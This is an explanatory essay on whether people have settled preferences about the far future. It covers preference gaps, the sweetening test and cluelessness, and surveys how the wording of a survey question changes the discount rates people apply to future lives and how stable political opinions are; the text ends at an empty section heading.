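# Whether People Have Stable Preferences About the Far Future, or Must Simply Decide

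## What it is to have, or lack, a preference about the far future

Preferences about the far future are rankings of the ways the world might go centuries or millennia from now. Someone might strongly prefer that humanity spread to other planets rather than stay on Earth and live more quietly, or the reverse. Economists and decision theorists usually assume that a rational person has a ranking of any two outcomes. Psychologists who question people about unfamiliar matters have reason to doubt that people always have a ranking before they are asked. Philosophers disagree about what a person without a ranking should do.

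The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), a survey of how philosophers use the word, defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation. It is subjective because it belongs to somebody, so Ana can prefer X to Y even if X is the worse outcome. It is comparative because it sets one thing against another. A person who hopes that people in the year 3000 will be happy has not stated a preference, because she hasn't said what alternative she is comparing this with or what she would give up for it.

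In one possible future, A, the year 3000 has 10 billion people at welfare level 60. In another, B, it has 30 billion people at level 30. Welfare levels measure how well a life goes for the person living it, and a life at level 30 is still well worth living. B has 50% more total welfare than A (900 billion units versus 600 billion), but average welfare in A is twice as high. A third future, A+, is the same as A except that everyone is at level 62.

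A person strictly prefers future A to future B if she ranks A above B, and she is indifferent if she judges them exactly equal. Most formal theories also assume completeness, which means that for any two options, she must either prefer one or be indifferent. A person with a preference gap (called incompleteness in technical writing) violates this assumption because she neither ranks one future above the other nor judges them equal.

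### The sweetening test

A reader who shrugs when asked to choose between A and B may be indifferent, may have a gap in their preferences, or may never have considered the matter. The shrug looks the same in all three cases. The standard way to tell indifference from a gap is sweetening, which means slightly improving one of the options.

Suppose a person has no preference between A and B, but prefers A+ to A because it has the same number of people and all of them are slightly better off. If she judged A and B exactly equal, she would have to prefer anything better than A to B as well, including A+. So if she still has no preference between A+ and B, she did not judge A and B equal, and has a gap in her preferences instead.

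Bales, Cohen and Handfield give a grim version of the test in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*. A flood threatens your mother, an avalanche threatens your father, and you have time to save only one of them. You then remember that the government gives free grief counselling to relatives of flood victims but not to relatives of avalanche victims. You would rather have the counselling than not, so saving your father now comes with a small bonus. At least some people would still not prefer to save their father. Similarly, in a trivial choice, someone torn between a picnic and bowling may stay torn when the tram fare to the picnic goes up by ten cents.

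In everyday English all these people are "indifferent", and Bales and colleagues mostly avoid the word for that reason. Here it always means exact equality, which requires precise weights. Suppose someone scores a future by adding its average welfare to a tenth of its total welfare in billions. A gets 60 + 60 = 120 and B gets 30 + 90 = 120, so she is indifferent between them, but she prefers A+, which gets 62 + 62 = 124. If she counted a ninth of the total instead of a tenth, she would prefer B to A, and if she counted an eleventh, she would prefer A to B. It is hard to believe that many people who care about both the average and the total weigh them so exactly, so people who shrug at the choice between A and B are probably not often indifferent in this sense.

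The test assumes that preference and indifference combine in the orderly way just described, but this assumption can fail when differences are very small. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the classic case of a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, yet the first and last are plainly different. A person who has no preference between A+ and B may likewise not have noticed a difference of two points of welfare, so it is worth checking first that she prefers A+ to A.

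The test is also better at finding gaps than at finding indifference. If she prefers A+ to B, she may have been indifferent between A and B, or she may have had a gap narrow enough for two points to close. Exact equality would be the better reading only if smaller and smaller improvements to either option were still enough to make her prefer it. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) examines the conditions that the inference needs and concludes that the argument, in any of its variants, need not reveal a problem for the possibility of rational choice.

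Some people shrug because the question is new to them. Their preference is unformed, meaning they had no settled ranking before anyone asked. Strictly speaking, they also have a gap, since they neither rank the futures nor think them tied, but we can't infer from this what they would think after an hour with the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts incomplete preferences by how a person could complete them. Sometimes there is exactly one way, because she already has a full ranking and needs only knowledge or reflection to discover it. Sometimes there are several ways, and nothing yet determines which she will take. Sometimes there is no way. For example, she may be unable to say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct, however long she thinks about it. When someone first shrugs at A and B, she could be in any of these three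 situations.

A person can lack a ranking without being confused. Someone who must choose one of five objects and knows which she likes best does not need to rank the other four. Bales and colleagues add that a person's acts have infinitely many possible outcomes, while she can perform only a limited number of computations in her lifetime, so keeping coherent preferences over all of those outcomes seems to be more than anyone can do. Rankings of how the year 3000 might go are an obvious omission, because ordinary life almost never calls for them.

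The lack of a preference may also show in behaviour. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete (2018)* cites Danan and Ziegelmeyer's proposal to treat two options as incomparable for a person whenever she will pay a small price to postpone choosing between them. This makes sense because someone who values the options exactly equally gains nothing by waiting. But a person might also pay to wait because she expects to learn more about the consequences of her choice, which is a problem of uncertainty rather than a missing preference.

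### Not knowing what an act will cause

Having no preference about the year 3000 is easy to confuse with not knowing what would affect it. A person may firmly prefer future A to future B and still have no idea whether a carbon tax, or a larger family, would make A more likely.

Philosophers call this lack of foresight cluelessness. In *Heuristics for clueless agents*, Thorstad and Mogensen (2020) hold that a person is clueless about an act's long-term effects only if she knows neither those effects nor the relevant chances. Their main example is choosing whether to get up early or sleep in. Getting up early might make someone more productive, and there is a very small chance that the extra work includes a book people will study for as long as they have studied Plato's *Republic*. Nobody can say which choice makes it more likely that an engineered pandemic will one day kill half of all living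 people.

Thorstad and Mogensen borrow the philosopher Hilary Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cluelessness. A man who helps an elderly woman across the street holds up traffic, which changes who conceives children and when. This might produce a genocidal dictator or prevent one. He has no more reason to expect one than the other, so his cluelessness is simple. Cluelessness is complex when the evidence pulls in different directions and nobody knows how to weigh it, as with the effects of anti-malarial bed nets on the size of future populations. If distant effects always balanced out, a person could ignore them and go by the foreseeable ones. Thorstad and Mogensen think such a balance would be a striking coincidence, because people can usually say too much about the possible effects of their actions.

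They worry about paralysis. If most of an act's expected value lies in its distant effects, and a person cannot assess those effects, it becomes unclear how she could be justified in doing anything. Gathering more evidence does not always solve the problem, since that is itself an act with unknown distant effects. They also dislike assigning a precise probability to everything, because everyday choices, such as when to set an alarm, would then depend on the difference between guesses like 10⁻¹⁶ and 10⁻¹⁴. They would instead let people use heuristics, simple procedures that reduce or even ignore information about long-term effects, because following such a procedure is often rational for a limited agent.

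Heuristics of this kind would not help a person who cannot rank A and B. Thorstad and Mogensen assume that the right act is the one with the best expected consequences, considered impartially, so what counts as better is already settled, and their agent just doesn't know how the alarm clock will affect the outcome. Suppose there were two buttons, one certain to bring about A and the other B. This would remove all cluelessness, so a person who wanted A all along would press the first button, but a person who could not rank A and B before would still be unable to rank them.

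A choice between policies depends on beliefs about what each policy would do as well as on preferences about the results. Someone who wavers over burying nuclear waste may be changing her mind about what burial would do, while her preferences stay the same. A question about outcomes that stipulates their causes comes closer to measuring her preferences.

Nobody will ever have the buttons. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by people's choices, without reference to what goes on in their minds, and on a strict version of his proposal hardly anyone could have a preference between A and B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the usual reply, which is that people seem to have preferences between things they can never choose between, such as winning one lottery prize rather than another, or particular configurations of Paradise. We can still ask people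 which future they prefer, and treat the answer either as behaviour or as a report on a state of mind. It makes sense to ask whether they had a preference to report only if we treat the answer as a report.

### Strength and stability

How strongly a person prefers A to B is a matter of how much she would give up to get it. Whether the preference is stable is another matter: does it stay the same when somebody repeats the question, or rewords it without changing its content? (In the formal literature "weak preference" is a technical term for "at least as good as". Here a weak preference is simply a slight one.)

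A preference can be weak and perfectly stable. Someone might slightly favour future A over future B whenever she is asked, now or in ten years and however the question is worded, yet not give up a cup of coffee to get it. Pure time preference, which is caring less about a benefit only because it comes later, can produce this pattern. At a discount rate of one per cent a year, a unit of welfare in the year 3000 counts for about one sixteen-thousandth of a unit today. But because A and B have the same date, the discount shrinks their values equally and doesn't change which one she prefers. She can therefore care very little about the year 3000 without having any gap in her preferences about it.

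It is also easy to imagine a preference that is strong but unstable. Suppose a woman hears on Monday that future A would have 20 billion fewer people with lives worth living than future B. She is appalled, and would give a month's salary to bring about B. On Friday she hears that B would halve everyone's quality of life, and would give the same amount to bring about A. Both descriptions fit the same pair of futures. If she had learned something new in between, this would be an ordinary change of mind, but only the wording changed.

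*Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* takes reversals like hers to show that people lack a clear, intuitive preference for each pair of options. That seems a fair reading in many cases, but she may also have misunderstood one of the descriptions. A stable answer doesn't prove that someone has a preference either, because people can repeat what they remember saying last month.

### What sets far-future outcomes apart

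People learn many of their own tastes by choosing, living with the result and adjusting, as when someone buys the wrong coat and finds out once the weather turns cold. According to a US National Science Foundation award abstract, reproduced on the grants website Grantome, people may know their own values well when they are familiar with a good and have long practice in valuing it. But they may care about things like a clean environment without knowing what these are worth to them, and may be unable to make even simple trade-offs. If that is true of clean air, which everyone has breathed, it should be even more true of the difference between A and B, because the person who chooses between them will never get feedback on the choice.

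She also has no experience of the outcomes to draw on. *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (Weber, 2006) cites converging evidence that associations and feelings shape people's sense of a risk as much as analysis does, or more. Since nobody has lived in the far future, people's associations with it have to come from elsewhere, most obviously from how it is described. This is one reason to expect wording to matter a great deal, though it is an inference from research on risk, not a direct finding about the year 3000.

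The people who would benefit do not exist yet, so nobody can ask them what they want or picture any one of them. Who comes to exist also depends on what happens in the meantime, so the 10 billion people in A would almost certainly be different individuals from the 30 billion in B. This makes the choice unlike most choices about other people, in which particular people gain and others lose.

The ways of life would also be strange. The year 3000 is 974 years away, and 974 years ago was 1052, before the Norman conquest of England. A farmer then could have understood a choice between more people and better-fed people, but he could hardly have weighed antibiotics against the emptying of the villages. Telling respondents more would only partly help. In *Risk*, a guide written for a committee of the US National Research Council, Fischhoff warns that a fully specified question can be so complex and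 unfamiliar that it overwhelms people and draws "potentially labile" answers, meaning answers that shift easily. A and B are very thin descriptions. Filling them in would mean saying how those billions govern themselves, what work they do and whether they have children, and each addition would give respondents something else to react to.

These difficulties grow with distance, so a settled view about the 2060s is poor evidence of a settled view about the year 3000. Over decades the difficulties are mild, because many people alive today will see the 2060s, their children will see later decades, and much of the world will still be recognisable. Over centuries everyone now living will die, but languages, cities and institutions may survive, and a person can care about what becomes of them. Over millennia even those may disappear. Longer spans are hard to take in at all. According to figures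 Thorstad and Mogensen cite, *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 300,000 years, Earth should remain habitable for complex life for around another billion years, and the last stars will burn out in about 100 trillion years.

### Three positions

There are three views about a person who shrugs at A and B. The first is that she already has a preference and a careful questioner can draw it out. *Knowing What You Want (2011)* calls this "an article of faith" among those who study such judgments, who assume that people have reasonably well-defined opinions and that questioning measures them neutrally. The second is that she may have no ready-made ranking, but reflection would bring one out. *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 2012) gives this view some support. It argues that people cannot know what they want in every possible situation and have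 to build specific preferences from more basic values, though a preference built this way need not have existed beforehand. The third is that if reflection yields nothing, she should simply decide, either by picking one future without a reason or by settling for herself what counts as a reason. The philosopher Robert Nozick's view of deliberation fits this third position. He wrote that "Reasons do not come with previously assigned weights", and on his view a person assigns the weights herself when she decides.

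## What people answer when asked about distant generations

Researchers studying attitudes toward distant generations usually ask people how many lives saved later are worth one life saved now, rather than which of two versions of the year 3000 they would prefer. The answer shows how much weight a person gives to the future, but she can give it a great deal of weight without knowing which version she would prefer. Still, researchers have asked this simpler question in many wordings and over many time spans, so the results do show how stable people's answers are when the wording changes.

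### One life now or 45 in a century

*Preferences for Life Saving Programs* (Cropper, Aydede and Portney, 1994) reports three telephone surveys: about 1,000 households in Maryland in late 1990, 564 around Washington, D.C. in spring 1991, and 1,000 across the United States that autumn. In the basic version, the interviewer said that pollution would kill 100 people this year and 200 people 25 years from now, and that the government could afford only one of two equally expensive programs. Program A would save 100 lives now, and Program B would save 200 lives in 25 years. The interviewer then asked again, with a larger number for B if the person had chosen A and a smaller number if the person had chosen B. Interviewers asked other households about lives saved 5, 10, 50 or 100 years from now.

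Cropper and colleagues varied the numbers from household to household in their telephone survey, then worked out from everyone's choices the number of later lives at which the sample would split evenly. The figures below therefore describe a median respondent, and respondents did not have to name them themselves.

| Years until the later lives | Later lives equal to one life now | Annual discount rate |
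|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 | 16.8% |
| 10 | 3 | 11.2% |
| 25 | 6 | 7.4% |
| 50 | 11 | 4.8% |
| 100 | 45 | 3.8% |

Suppose the weight of a life shrinks by the same proportion every year. If 45 lives in 100 years match one today, then (1 + r)¹⁰⁰ = 45, so the annual rate r is 45^(1/100) − 1, or about 3.9 per cent. Cropper and colleagues compound continuously, which gives ln(45)/100, or 3.8 per cent. At that rate, the number of later lives needed to match one present life doubles about every 18 years.

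Households' answers depended on the numbers they were given, which varied. More households chose B when it saved more lives relative to A, and more chose A when the delay was longer. But answers varied widely around the median. When the delay was 100 years, 47 per cent preferred saving 100 people now to saving 7,000 people later. At every time span shown in the published graphs, about 10 per cent chose the later program even when it saved fewer people. The 3.8 per cent rate is a midpoint between people who seem to disagree substantially, so it shouldn't be treated as an opinion that Americans held in 1990.

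### Attention to the length of the delay

The median discount rate for lives in the table falls from 17 per cent over five years to under 4 per cent over a hundred, whereas a person who discounted at a constant rate would give the same percentage in every row. *The Fragility of Time* (Ebert and Prelec, 2007) attributes falling rates to people paying too little attention to the length of a delay. They tend to sort outcomes into "now" and "later", and a long delay reduces the value of an outcome only a little more than a short one does.

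Ebert and Prelec write the weight of an outcome t years away as f(t) = exp(−(at)ᵇ). Here a measures impatience and b measures sensitivity to the length of the delay. If b is 1, the formula is ordinary discounting at a constant rate. If b is close to 0, all future dates get nearly the same reduced weight.

Suppose a is 0.5, and something makes a person attend more closely to time, so that her b rises from 0.5 to 1. The weight she gives to an outcome six months away rises from 0.61 to 0.78, and the weight she gives to one eight years away falls from 0.14 to 0.02, because six months now seems short to her and eight years seems long. The dividing line is at 1/a, here two years, where changing b does not affect the weight.

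Ebert and Prelec found this crossing pattern in four experiments. They drew attention to time by having the same people value rewards at several dates, telling people to attend to the delay, and showing them a visual cue for its length. In the remaining experiment, they reduced it by putting people under time pressure. Similar attempts to draw attention to money had little effect, apparently because people attend to money anyway.

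The rewards were money, restaurant meals and goods from an online store, so the result may well not apply to other people's lives. Still, the formula fits the telephone surveys fairly well. With b at 0.5 and a at 0.144, it gives 2.3, 3.3, 6.7, 14.6 and 44.5 later lives for the five time spans, close to the medians except at 50 years.

The choice of formula makes little difference within the first century but an enormous one beyond it. If we extend the constant 3.8 per cent rate to the year 3000, one life now is worth more than 10 quadrillion lives then. Ebert and Prelec's formula, with the values above, gives about 140,000. A curve that Cropper and colleagues also fitted, in which the discount rate is about 0.8 divided by the number of years, gives about 240. All three figures are extrapolations, and they differ so much that a survey stopping at 100 years could not tell us how people value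 lives in the year 3000, even if every respondent had a firm view.

It is also unclear whether the hurried answer or the attentive one better reflects what a person wants. Ebert and Prelec use discounting at a constant rate as their standard, so they count insensitivity to delay as a fault. But they acknowledge an argument for ignoring time completely and weighting certain future satisfaction the same as present satisfaction. If a respondent accepts that argument, paying attention to how long 974 years is could move her answer further from what she thinks is right.

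### Other ways of asking

In 2003 Shane Frederick, one of the main critics of these surveys, published a study in which he asked 401 people the question in different formats. According to *How to measure time preferences* (Hardisty, Thompson and colleagues, 2013), he used seven formats, including choices between programs, ratings, and "matching" questions. In a matching question, respondents state how many lives saved in the future would be as good as 100 lives saved now. Matching produced lower discount rates than choice, and answers in many of the formats showed no preference for present generations over future ones.

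Frederick suspected that the choice format hints at an answer. Someone offered 100 lives now or 200 later may conclude that later lives ought to count for less, because "otherwise, why would the experimenter be asking the question". A matching question doesn't suggest a number in this way, but if it mentions 100 lives now, the easiest answer is 100, which produces a discount rate of zero whether or not the respondent has thought about future generations.

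Hardisty and colleagues compared matching with choice questions, using hypothetical gains and losses of money up to 50 years away. Matching seemed to give fewer hints about the expected answer, but choice questions better predicted whether people smoked and whether they paid off their credit cards. Researchers studying everyday impatience therefore have some reason to use choice questions. It is much harder to say which method to use for questions about the lives of people in 2126, because there is no everyday habit like smoking to check the answers against.

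Smaller changes, such as asking how many present lives would match 100 future lives instead of the reverse, can also alter the trade-off considerably. Offering a third option may matter too. *Do people favour policies that protect future generations* describes a representative British survey of nearly 10,000 people, who chose among three policies that divided benefits differently between their own generation, their children's and their grandchildren's. One set of policies would save lives and another would protect against floods. For both, most people chose equal or greater benefits for later generations over the policy that most benefited their own. Perhaps the three-way choice made people think about sharing fairly, whereas the American question made them think about an emergency. The beneficiaries were also less remote, since many respondents will have known their own grandchildren.

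*Intertemporal Empathy Decline* (Coleman and DeSteno, 2024) reports a much stronger preference for the present. It asked 672 online participants whether they would rather treat three people for a respiratory disease now or 300 people in 50 years. On a scale from 1 (definitely the three) to 7 (definitely the 300), the average answer was 3.2, slightly on the side of the three. A person exactly balanced between these options would be discounting at ln(100)/50, or 9.2 per cent a year, nearly twice the median rate in the American telephone surveys for the same span. But Coleman and DeSteno had used pretesting to find a question whose answers would spread out around a middle value, so an average near the middle isn't surprising.

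| Question | Typical answer | Annual discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two programs, 100 years apart (Cropper and colleagues) | 45 later lives equal one life now | 3.8% |
| Two programs, 50 years apart (Cropper and colleagues) | 11 later lives equal one life now | 4.8% |
| Scale from 3 patients now to 300 in 50 years (Coleman and DeSteno) | Slightly favours the 3 | Over 9.2% |
| Many of Frederick's formats | No preference for the present generation | 0% |
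| Three policies for three generations (*Do people favour policies that protect future generations*) | Equal or greater benefits for later generations | No sign of discounting |

The rows differ in more than their wording. They come from two countries and span about three decades, and some ask about treating a disease while others ask about saving lives. Frederick's survey is the strongest evidence that the format itself changes the answer, because he varied the format within it. If the same population can discount future lives steeply in one format and not at all in another, we can't infer from either result alone how much they value those lives.

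### How many generations count

Researchers can also ask people how far ahead we ought to look, instead of asking them to trade lives. *Mapping prescriptive beliefs on seventh generation stewardship and increasing the temporal scope of intergenerational concern* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies with 3,876 Americans. Seventh generation stewardship is the principle, often traced to the Great Law of the Haudenosaunee (Iroquois) Confederacy, that people should consider how each decision will affect the seventh generation after them.

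In the first study, 603 people read that most people feel an obligation to protect the world for future generations but differ over how many generations to consider. They then typed the number that "we" should have in mind when making collective decisions, counting a generation as 25 years. Law and colleagues separately analysed a minority who had shown high concern for future people without caring less about more distant ones. The other participants named nine generations on average, or about 225 years, and the minority named about 19. A second study asked how far ahead the government should look when it makes laws. The average was about eight generations for the other participants and about 14 for the minority.

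The average answer of nine generations may be weaker support for the seventh-generation principle than it seems, for two reasons. Respondents were told that concern for the future is a universal value before being asked how much of it they have. The answers also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 17, so a fairly small number of people who answered 50 or 100 must have pulled the average up, and the typical respondent probably named fewer than nine.

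The year 3000 is 39 generations away by this count, well beyond either average. In two supplementary studies, Law and colleagues asked about 100 future generations in groups of five, and found that concern was close to zero after about 50 generations, or 1,250 years. One study gave people 100 "moral points" to divide between the present and all later generations. Even an equal split would have left each group of five generations with only about five points, so the low numbers were partly a result of the task. The other study asked about moral obligation without a fixed total to divide, and it also showed a decline, which makes the result more believable.

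An answer to "how many generations?" is also less definite than it sounds. Someone who types "9" may think that the tenth generation doesn't matter or that nobody can predict what will help it, or may have chosen nine because it seemed a respectable answer.

### Uncertainty and distress

In *The Probabilistic Price of Life Across Time*, Kyle Fiore Law and three co-authors (2024) tried to separate distance in time from uncertainty in six studies with a total of 5,095 Americans. In the first study, 246 people made 44 choices each between saving one person alive today for certain and trying to save ten people who would live 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 years from now. The chance of saving the ten ranged from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten.

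Someone who counts every life equally and goes by the expected number of lives saved should be indifferent between saving one life now and a 10 per cent chance of saving ten later, because each saves one life on average. Law and colleagues illustrate their method with the example of a participant who switches to the future option when its chance of success reaches about 75 per cent. For her, an expected 7.5 lives later are worth one life now. That amounts to discounting at 2 per cent a year if the ten people live 100 years from now, but only 0.002 per cent a year if they live 100,000 years from now. If she also dislikes gambling with lives, these rates overstate how much the delay itself matters to her.

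Participants chose the future more often as its chance of success rose, but they demanded a higher chance the further away the ten people were. The second finding covers only participants who had a clear switching point at each distance. It leaves out anyone whose choices went back and forth, and those people are the most likely to have had no settled view.

People may also cite uncertainty about the future because it sounds better than saying they don't care much about distant generations. But the last three studies in the series suggested that people's sense of certainty affects their concern for future generations rather than the reverse, so uncertainty is more than an excuse for at least some respondents.

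Feelings might matter as well. In another experiment, Coleman and DeSteno had 399 people read about Mary, who trips while jogging and breaks her ankle. Half read that this happened in 2022, and half that it happened in 2047. On a nine-point scale, people who read about 2047 felt slightly less distress about Mary's injury (by about a quarter of a standard deviation). The result was the same in the study of 672 people, where Mary had trouble breathing. In both studies, the difference in predicted pain was about half as large as the difference in distress, and too small to rule out chance. People may therefore think future pain is slightly milder, but this would not account for most of the difference in distress.

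No program has to work for Mary's ankle to hurt, so doubts about whether help will arrive can't easily explain the difference in distress. But feeling less distressed isn't the same as preferring to help someone else. Participants who had just read about the future Mary felt less distress than the others, yet leaned less towards the three present patients when choosing between three and 300. The future Mary is also jogging in 2047, long before the year 3000, and may already be alive today.

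### People who have thought about it

Most respondents in these surveys had probably never considered the question before. Many members of the effective altruism movement, who try to use evidence and argument to do as much good as they can, have considered it. *Time preferences for impact in the EA community* (Jamie E and David_Moss, 2024) reports how 377 members answered a question in a survey that ran from December 2023 to January 2024. The question asked for their time preferences about the benefits of their actions, leaving aside how easy those benefits would be to achieve.

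The largest group, 44 per cent, said they were "at least roughly indifferent" between benefiting someone today and benefiting someone equally at any future time. Another 25 per cent said that the value of a benefit declines by some percentage each year. A further 17 per cent made no distinction within a generation but valued helping the current generation substantially more than later ones. Eleven per cent fitted none of the descriptions. Very few people valued future benefits more than present ones.

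So even people in the same movement who had thought about the matter didn't agree. The respondents who named a yearly rate of decline were just as divided. Of these 88, 21 said 5 per cent and 19 said 1 per cent, the two most common answers. The difference is large over a century. At 1 per cent a year, one life now is worth about 2.7 lives a hundred years from now, and at 5 per cent it is worth about 169. Someone who picked 5 per cent was therefore giving future lives less weight than the median household did in 1990, and it is unlikely that all 21 had worked this out. One and five are also round numbers of the kind people give when they are estimating.

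The 44 per cent is hard to interpret because effective altruists are an unusual group. Many of them support longtermism, the view that protecting distant generations should take priority over present problems. People who find arguments for this view attractive are more likely to join the movement, and those who stay hear the arguments often. So we can't tell whether reflection led these people to give equal weight to the future or whether they already did so. Jamie E and David_Moss also warn that the question was complex and may have been hard to answer.

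The answer "roughly indifferent" is also ambiguous. A person who has decided that dates are morally irrelevant would choose it, and so might a person who can't rank present and future benefits at all.

### Three explanations for a low weight

People may give future lives a low weight because of pure time preference, because they doubt that the benefit will arrive, or because they have no view but must give an answer. In *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) use "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a later consequence, including doubt that it will happen. In the studies they reviewed, mostly about money and other personal benefits, annual discount rates ran from −6 per cent to infinity, and the range was not narrowing as research went on. They attribute the spread partly to differences in method and partly to the attempt to combine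 many different considerations in one number.

When someone takes $100 today over $110 next month, pure time preference is a kind of impatience. It is less clear what it would be when the choice is between lives, because a respondent who prefers to save a stranger today isn't waiting for anything in 2126. *Valuing future life and future lives* (Frederick, 2006) separates discounting one's own future welfare from discounting the welfare of other people who will be alive later. A person may care less about those people because they are remote strangers, not because of the date. The 17 per cent of effective altruists who favoured the current generation but ignored dates within it seem to think this way. A survey that offers only "now" and "in 100 years" would record them as having pure time preference.

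There is good evidence that doubt matters too. Cropper and colleagues asked people who had always chosen to save lives today why they did so. In the Washington survey, which used delays of 25 and 50 years for this group, 31 per cent said technological progress would provide ways to save people in the future, and 15 per cent said the future is uncertain. Neither reason implies that a future life matters less. Another 32 per cent said one should live day by day, which is closer to pure time preference, although they might also have meant that nobody knows what tomorrow will bring.

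Frederick and colleagues point out that telling people to ignore uncertainty may not be enough, because in ordinary life a delay nearly always brings some risk. They describe an experiment by Gideon Keren and Peter Roelofsma in which 82 per cent of people preferred 100 florins immediately to 110 florins in a month. When both payments had a 50 per cent chance of arriving, only 39 per cent preferred the earlier one. This suggests that much of the apparent impatience was a preference for certainty.

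Of the studies about lives, Law's 2024 experiments do the most to separate doubt about success from placing less value on distant people, because they state the chance of success and vary it independently of the date. People still demanded more certainty for more distant generations, so doubt can't be the whole explanation if they believed the stated chances. But a 100 per cent chance of saving ten people 100,000 years from now is hard to believe. The effective altruism survey asks about time preference more directly, but it relies on people to describe their own values correctly. People's choices in the American telephone survey can't separate the two explanations without the reasons they gave afterwards.

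None of these studies was designed to find people with no view, but there are signs of them in the results. In the national telephone survey, 21 per cent of those who always chose the future program couldn't say why. But a person can have a firm preference without being able to explain it, and people are good at thinking of reasons for answers they have just made up. Answers that change with the format of the question are better evidence, but in most of this research different people answered the different versions, so we can't tell which individuals lacked a view.

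Interviewers could test whether people who call two options equally good are indifferent between them by slightly improving one. If someone says that 100 lives now and 100 lives in a century are equally good, the interviewer could ask her to choose between 100 now and 101 in a century. If she still has no preference, she has a preference gap, meaning that she neither prefers one of the original options nor values them equally. A discount rate of zero calculated from her first answer would then misrepresent her values.

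## Whether a settled preference lies behind the answers

The surveys on future lives generally questioned people only once, so nobody knows whether they would have given the same answers a month later. Political scientists have been asking the same people the same questions repeatedly since the 1940s. So many people changed their answers that researchers still argue about whether most of the public has opinions on most political issues.

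### Converse's coin flippers

In the late 1950s, interviewers from the University of Michigan put the same policy questions to the same American voters three times, about two years apart. On a typical question, only 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive rounds, when 10 in 20 would have done so by flipping coins. The political scientist Philip Converse concluded in 1964 that large parts of the electorate had no real opinion on matters that politicians had been fighting over for years, and gave an answer only because an interviewer wanted one. Such answers became known as non-attitudes.

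Suppose a share s of people hold a fixed view and always give the same answer, while everyone else answers at random. On a two-way question, half of the random answers will match the previous round, so the share of people who repeat themselves is s + (1 − s)/2. If 70 per cent repeat themselves, s is 0.4, which means 40 per cent have a view and another 30 per cent look as if they do. Converse's figure of 13 in 20 gives an s of 0.3.

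Zaller and Feldman (1992) point out that two rounds of a survey can't show that this model is right, because a person who switches sides may have changed her mind. They add that surveys with three and five rounds suggest almost all of the switching is random.

Converse used his third round to test his model. The question that fitted it best was whether the government should leave things like electric power and housing to private business. If the model is right, everyone who switched sides between the first two rounds was guessing, so their second answers should not predict their third. Those who didn't switch are a mixture of people with fixed views and guessers who happened to give the same answer twice, and the model predicts a correlation of 0.47 between their second and third answers. Converse found a correlation of 0.004 for those who switched and 0.49 for those who didn't. Other questions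 fitted less well, which he attributed to a small number of people who really were changing their minds.

Converse's results give little reason to expect steady answers about the year 3000. Answers were steadier on jobs and racial discrimination than on foreign aid, and he thought that stability fell as a subject became more remote from people's lives. But voters who had brought up an issue unprompted elsewhere in the interview gave much steadier answers about it. Someone who reads about space settlement every week might therefore give steadier answers about the far future than the average voter gave about housing.

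Converse also considered that the people who seemed to be guessing might care a great deal about the question and be perfectly torn. He rejected this because making a statement slightly easier or harder to agree with should tip someone who is evenly balanced, and he expected his guessers to keep guessing over a wide range of wordings. This argument is close to the sweetening test, and it overlooks people with a preference gap, who may stay torn after a slight change. Random answers may therefore come from people who have thought hard about the question. Someone may have compared future A (10 billion people with very good lives) with future B (30 billion with decent ones), be unable to rank them, and answer at random when an interviewer forces her to choose.

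### Vague questions or noisy people

Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, instead attributed the inconsistency to vague questions. One of the Michigan statements was that the United States should give economic help to poorer countries even if they can't pay for it. A voter who favours famine relief but not loans to dictators could honestly agree one year and disagree the next. Achen estimated that this sort of vagueness accounted for nearly all of the inconsistency in the main earlier study.

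If vague wording adds random noise to a real opinion, averaging answers to several questions should remove much of it. Suppose answers to a single question correlate at 0.4 between two rounds, and everything else is independent noise. The average of ten such questions will correlate at (10 × 0.4)/(1 + 9 × 0.4), or 0.87. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, used averages of this kind and argued that most of the public has stable opinions, at least on broad areas of policy. *Static stability and evolving constraint* also reports a surprising degree of stability in panels from the 1970s, 1990s and 2010s, once the analysis allows for measurement error.

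A steady average shows that a person leans one way across a group of issues, but not that she has a view on each one. Ten questions that ask a respondent to weigh numbers of people against quality of life might show that she reliably leans towards quality. She might still have no ranking of two particular options until somebody asks, and then work one out from her general leaning.

Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, blame neither the respondents nor the questions for unstable answers. They asked people the same two-option question twice in one survey, with a few similar questions in between so that nobody would notice the repetition. People are unlikely to change their minds in so short a time, yet across 53 surveys an average of 23 per cent changed their answers. Four attempts to improve badly worded questions made no clear difference. Prompting people with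 the same thought before both rounds did not help either.

Jenke and King attribute much of the switching to randomness in how people decide. In one experiment they told people that candidate A had a three in four chance of being the better candidate, and asked them to vote in four races. The best strategy is to vote for A every time, but 45 per cent didn't. This is weaker evidence of randomness than it looks, because a person may split her votes on purpose, as a hedge, and might split them the same way tomorrow.

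Their case that people do have preferences also concerns the major issues of the day, which voters hear about constantly, so it gives us little reason to expect a ready preference between A and B. They also found that people switched answers more often on questions that took longer to read and answer. Almost nobody changed their answer about their gender, whereas 53 per cent changed their answer on a wordy seven-point scale about environmental regulation. That isn't worse than chance, since seven options give people more ways to change. Any question that fairly described two civilisations would also be wordy.

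A 23 per cent rate of switching fits Converse's model if 54 per cent of people have fixed views and 46 per cent are guessing. But the same rate is equally consistent with nobody guessing and everyone having a real leaning that they follow 87 per cent of the time.

| | 54% have fixed views, 46% guess | Everyone follows a leaning 87% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Switch between rounds one and two | 23% | 23% |
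| Of those who switched, keep the new answer in round three | 50% | 50% |
| Of those who didn't switch, give the same answer in round three | 85% | 85% |
| Give the same answer ten times running | 54% | 24% |

The first three rows are identical, which is a problem for Converse's test. Someone who has said yes once and no once could as easily have slipped the first time as the second, so her third answer is equally likely to be yes or no even if she has a leaning. Three rounds of a two-way question therefore can't distinguish people with no preference from people who have one but sometimes answer against it, though ten rounds could.

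### The same kidneys, ten times

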